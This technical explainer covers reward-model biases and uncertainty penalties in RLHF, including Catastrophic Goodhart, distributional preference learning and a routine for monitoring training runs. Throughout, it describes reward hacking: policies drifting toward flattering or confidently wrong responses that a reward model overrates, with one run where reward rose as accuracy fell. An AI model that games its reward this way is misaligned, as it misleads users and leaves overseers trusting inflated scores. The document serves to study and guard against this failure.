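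The length bias has reversed in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older model favoured padded answers to mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. An ensemble of such models could agree in penalising length, and its variance would then not reveal the error. All five models in the study also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

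Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length and hedging by removing the corresponding direction from the hidden state, but this method worked poorly on flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias pushes the policy towards others. It cites experiments in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

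### How a penalty selects confident errors

A variance penalty can lead the policy to shared errors. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of response, and training maximises the mean predicted reward minus one standard deviation, with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

| | Sound | Bizarre | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted mean | 3.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
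| Penalised reward | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Share before training | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Share after training, no penalty | Below 0.1% | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |
| Share after training, with penalty | 1.6% | Below 0.1% | 98.4% |

The penalty stops the policy from writing bizarre responses, the worst outcome, but average quality still falls from about 3.5 to 2.0. The average standard deviation also falls, from 0.43 to 0.30, so the policy looks safer by the developer's measure. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the flattering response has the lowest standard deviation of the three.

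A test on held-out data wouldn't have predicted how often the reward model overrates flattering responses with low variance after the policy is trained. Before training, only about one in a thousand low-variance responses is flattering, so low variance does indicate an accurate reward. After training, nearly all of them are flattering, because the policy now almost always produces the kind of response that the unchanged reward model confidently overrates.

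*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the condition for reward hacking as a bad response having a higher predicted reward than the truly best one. A penalty changes which responses meet this condition, but it removes the danger only if no bad response meets it afterward. Even a bad response with a mediocre reward can slow training, because the policy may stall near it.

The same problem affects best-of-n sampling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores follow Gaussians with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly $n^\star$ answers, where

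$$\log n^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

These standard deviations describe the spread of scores across answers, not the predictive variance of one answer. With means of 3 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 answers. Suppose a penalty lowers the most uncertain wrong scores, reducing their standard deviation to 1.25 without changing either mean. The crossover then moves to about 3,000 answers, but beyond that point confident wrong answers still score highest.

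### Heavy-tailed errors

Most penalties in use treat a reward's error as roughly Gaussian, which implies that very large errors are practically impossible. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t$ of 1 or more. The variance is only 0.75, yet one response in 1,000 has an error above 10. If a head is trained on 500 ratings of similar responses, there is a 61% chance that its training data contains no error that large. Even if the head predicts the correct variance, the Gaussian penalty at $\beta = 1$ subtracts only 0.375. The exact pessimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derive would subtract an infinite amount, because the average of $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ is infinite. For such cases, they suggest a penalty based on the low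 quantiles of the reward distribution.

A KL penalty also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. In the example, a policy that puts 1% of its probability on responses with errors above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Putting one part in 100,000 on errors above a million gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. Both policies behave like the starting model almost all the time, so their true quality may not improve at all. With Gaussian errors of the same variance, a gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 150.

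Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to this failure than PPO because it can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, while PPO has no such limit. With 512 samples, a one-in-a-billion response remains extremely rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

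Kwa and colleagues describe a failure that could happen, but the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed. The Starling 7B reward model's rewards for 16,000 Llama responses were close to Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. A developer can rule out the unbounded case by limiting the reward, for example with a binned head whose scores run from 0 to 4.

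Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can keep rising when reward errors are light-tailed, but only if the errors are independent of quality. Rewarding padding breaks this assumption if padding also makes answers worse.

### Distributional preference learning

Variance can also be high when nothing is wrong with the reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is and which instructions they followed.

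"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters greatly to the rest. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.5 points when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.6 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model therefore gives it the lower reward, even if the minority gained 1,000 points.

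Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. They also prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone.

Distributional preference learning (DPL) estimates how much the value of a response varies with the hidden context. Its Gaussian version predicts a mean and standard deviation for each response and minimises

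$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where raters preferred response $a$ to $b$. This is the general form of Thurstone's model, without the extra sigmoid noise in PURM. As in PURM, the absolute size of the variances has no fixed meaning. The other version predicts probabilities $\hat p$ for ten evenly spaced values and minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i,j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_j \mid b)\,O_{ij}$$

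where $O_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ exceeds $u_j$, 0 if it is lower and one half for a tie. Both versions draw the two values independently, although the same rater, with the same hidden context, judges both responses.

To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, they use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

which is the share of the variation in value that the prompt and response explain. Rescaling all the values doesn't affect it.

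The first test of distributional preference learning (DPL) used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$, and one above 0.8 is worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability. The average value of every option is therefore $a$. But option 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons and option 0.9 wins only 50%, so ordinary training ranks 0.79 above 0.9, even though 0.9 is worth more on average. DPL correctly predicted high variance for the options above 0.8.

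The main experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Raters had judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. In the original data, the prompt usually shows which rule applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half under the opposite rule. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting data and tested it on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often the model scores the harmful response higher.

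| Labels and score | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary model | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary model | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, Gaussian DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, Gaussian DPL, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten-value DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten-value DPL, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

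Scoring by the 1% quantile is risk-averse because it rates a response by its value in nearly the worst context. A harmful but informative answer scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its 1% quantile is low. The number of preferred harmful responses fell from 47 with the ordinary model to 25 with the ten-value version and 38 with the Gaussian version, which also lost about 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. When scored by their means, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, so the benefit comes entirely from the spread.

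The Gaussian version's $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. DPL therefore detected the conflict without information about which rule produced each label. However, the relabelling made that conflict unusually strong, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the risk-averse scores.

### Which variance to penalise

Risk aversion works well for jailbreaks because a response that is terrible under one rule should lose even if it is excellent under the other. But it gives a bad result in the Pell Grant example. Mentioning the grant has a mean value of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so its mean minus one standard deviation is −2.6. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The penalty therefore favors leaving the grant out, as the majority prefers, even when the reward model's estimate of the mean is exact.

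Penalising disagreement can also make a policy's writing bland. Suppose half of readers rate a distinctive story 4 and the other half 2, while ratings of a conventional story average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The distinctive story has the higher mean, 3.0, but subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives it a score of 2.0 and the conventional story 2.2.

The case for penalising only epistemic uncertainty is that a correct mean needs no correction. Suppose ratings of a response have a true variance of 1.5. The error variance of their average is 0.375 with four ratings and about 0.004 with 400. At $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian penalty on this error falls from 0.19 to 0.002, while a penalty on the total variance falls only from 0.94 to 0.75. Under the total-variance penalty, the policy therefore keeps avoiding the response even when the developer knows its average rating precisely.

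Banerjee and colleagues make the case for counting all noise in the reward, including noise from limited data, random variation in training and differences of opinion. Their theory uses the full covariance, regardless of its source. If a developer wants to avoid making the policy worse, an unreliable reward is a risk whatever the cause. But they treat all the noise as deviation from one true reward, and when people want different things, there may be no such reward.

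A developer may not be able to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A variance head trained on single ratings mixes rater disagreement with its own errors, and a small ensemble estimates epistemic variance poorly. The distinction also depends on what the input includes. In the DPL experiment, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness looks like disagreement only because the input doesn't include the labelling rule. If the input included the rule or the rater's circumstances, the model could learn some of the differences that now count as aleatoric uncertainty. Shared bias doesn't appear in either kind of uncertainty.

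A sensible default is to penalise ensemble disagreement or the uncertainty of a Bayesian head, but not rater disagreement on questions of taste. On safety questions, using a low quantile of the ratings is easier to justify. If a developer has only the total variance, repeated ratings help to interpret it. For example, if 50 flagged responses each receive four new ratings, and the ratings have a variance of 1.5, the average rating has a standard error of about 0.09. If the average predicted reward is 0.5 higher than the average rating, the reward model overrates these responses. If the two averages match, the developer should also check smaller groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

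### Monitoring a training run

Since no uncertainty measure can detect an error that all its components share, developers need new judgements during training. A practical routine has five steps:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals and sample several responses to each of a fixed set of held-out prompts.
2. Record the mean rewards and variances separately, along with simple features such as length, lists, hedges and refusals.
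3. Ask people who can't see the rewards to compare a random sample of the responses with the starting policy's. Use questions with checkable answers where possible.
4. Label a second sample of responses with high rewards and low variances, which is where confident errors collect. Keep it out of the estimate of overall quality.
5. Redraw the risk-coverage curve for each saved policy from the random sample, after labelling pairs of its own responses.

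The trends are most informative together.

| Reward | Variance | Judged quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The policy is finding good, familiar responses |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The policy is exploiting uncertain rewards |
| Rises | Falls | Flat or falls | The policy is exploiting a shared bias or confident errors |
| Flat | Falls | Falls | The penalty is too strong |

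In the third case, a stronger variance penalty is the wrong remedy, as the example with flattery shows. The developer should stop the run, find out what the new responses have in common, and add judgements that correct how the reward model scores that feature. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy on school mathematics problems improved early and then declined while the reward from several evaluators kept rising, a problem revealed only by checking against the correct answers.

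For best-of-n sampling, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related check that uses labelled outcomes to test whether the highest-scoring candidates are really the best. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts how conservatively it selects candidates based on the distribution of the top scores. This requires no labels, but it can't show whether the high scores are accurate.

The random sample has to be fairly large. With 400 comparisons at each stage, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points could be due to chance. With 1,600 comparisons at each stage, it is about 1.8 points.

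A language model can supply more judgements at less cost, but it may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with a reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those data. Judges can also disagree. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to open-ended quality.

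Human raters can also share the bias. If they enjoy flattery, new ratings will confirm the reward model's mistake. To guard against this, a developer can use a fixed set of matched pairs, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose two responses differ only in padding, formatting or flattery. Careful raters should decide in advance which response should score higher. Scoring the pairs takes seconds, so the developer can repeat the test every time the reward model changes.
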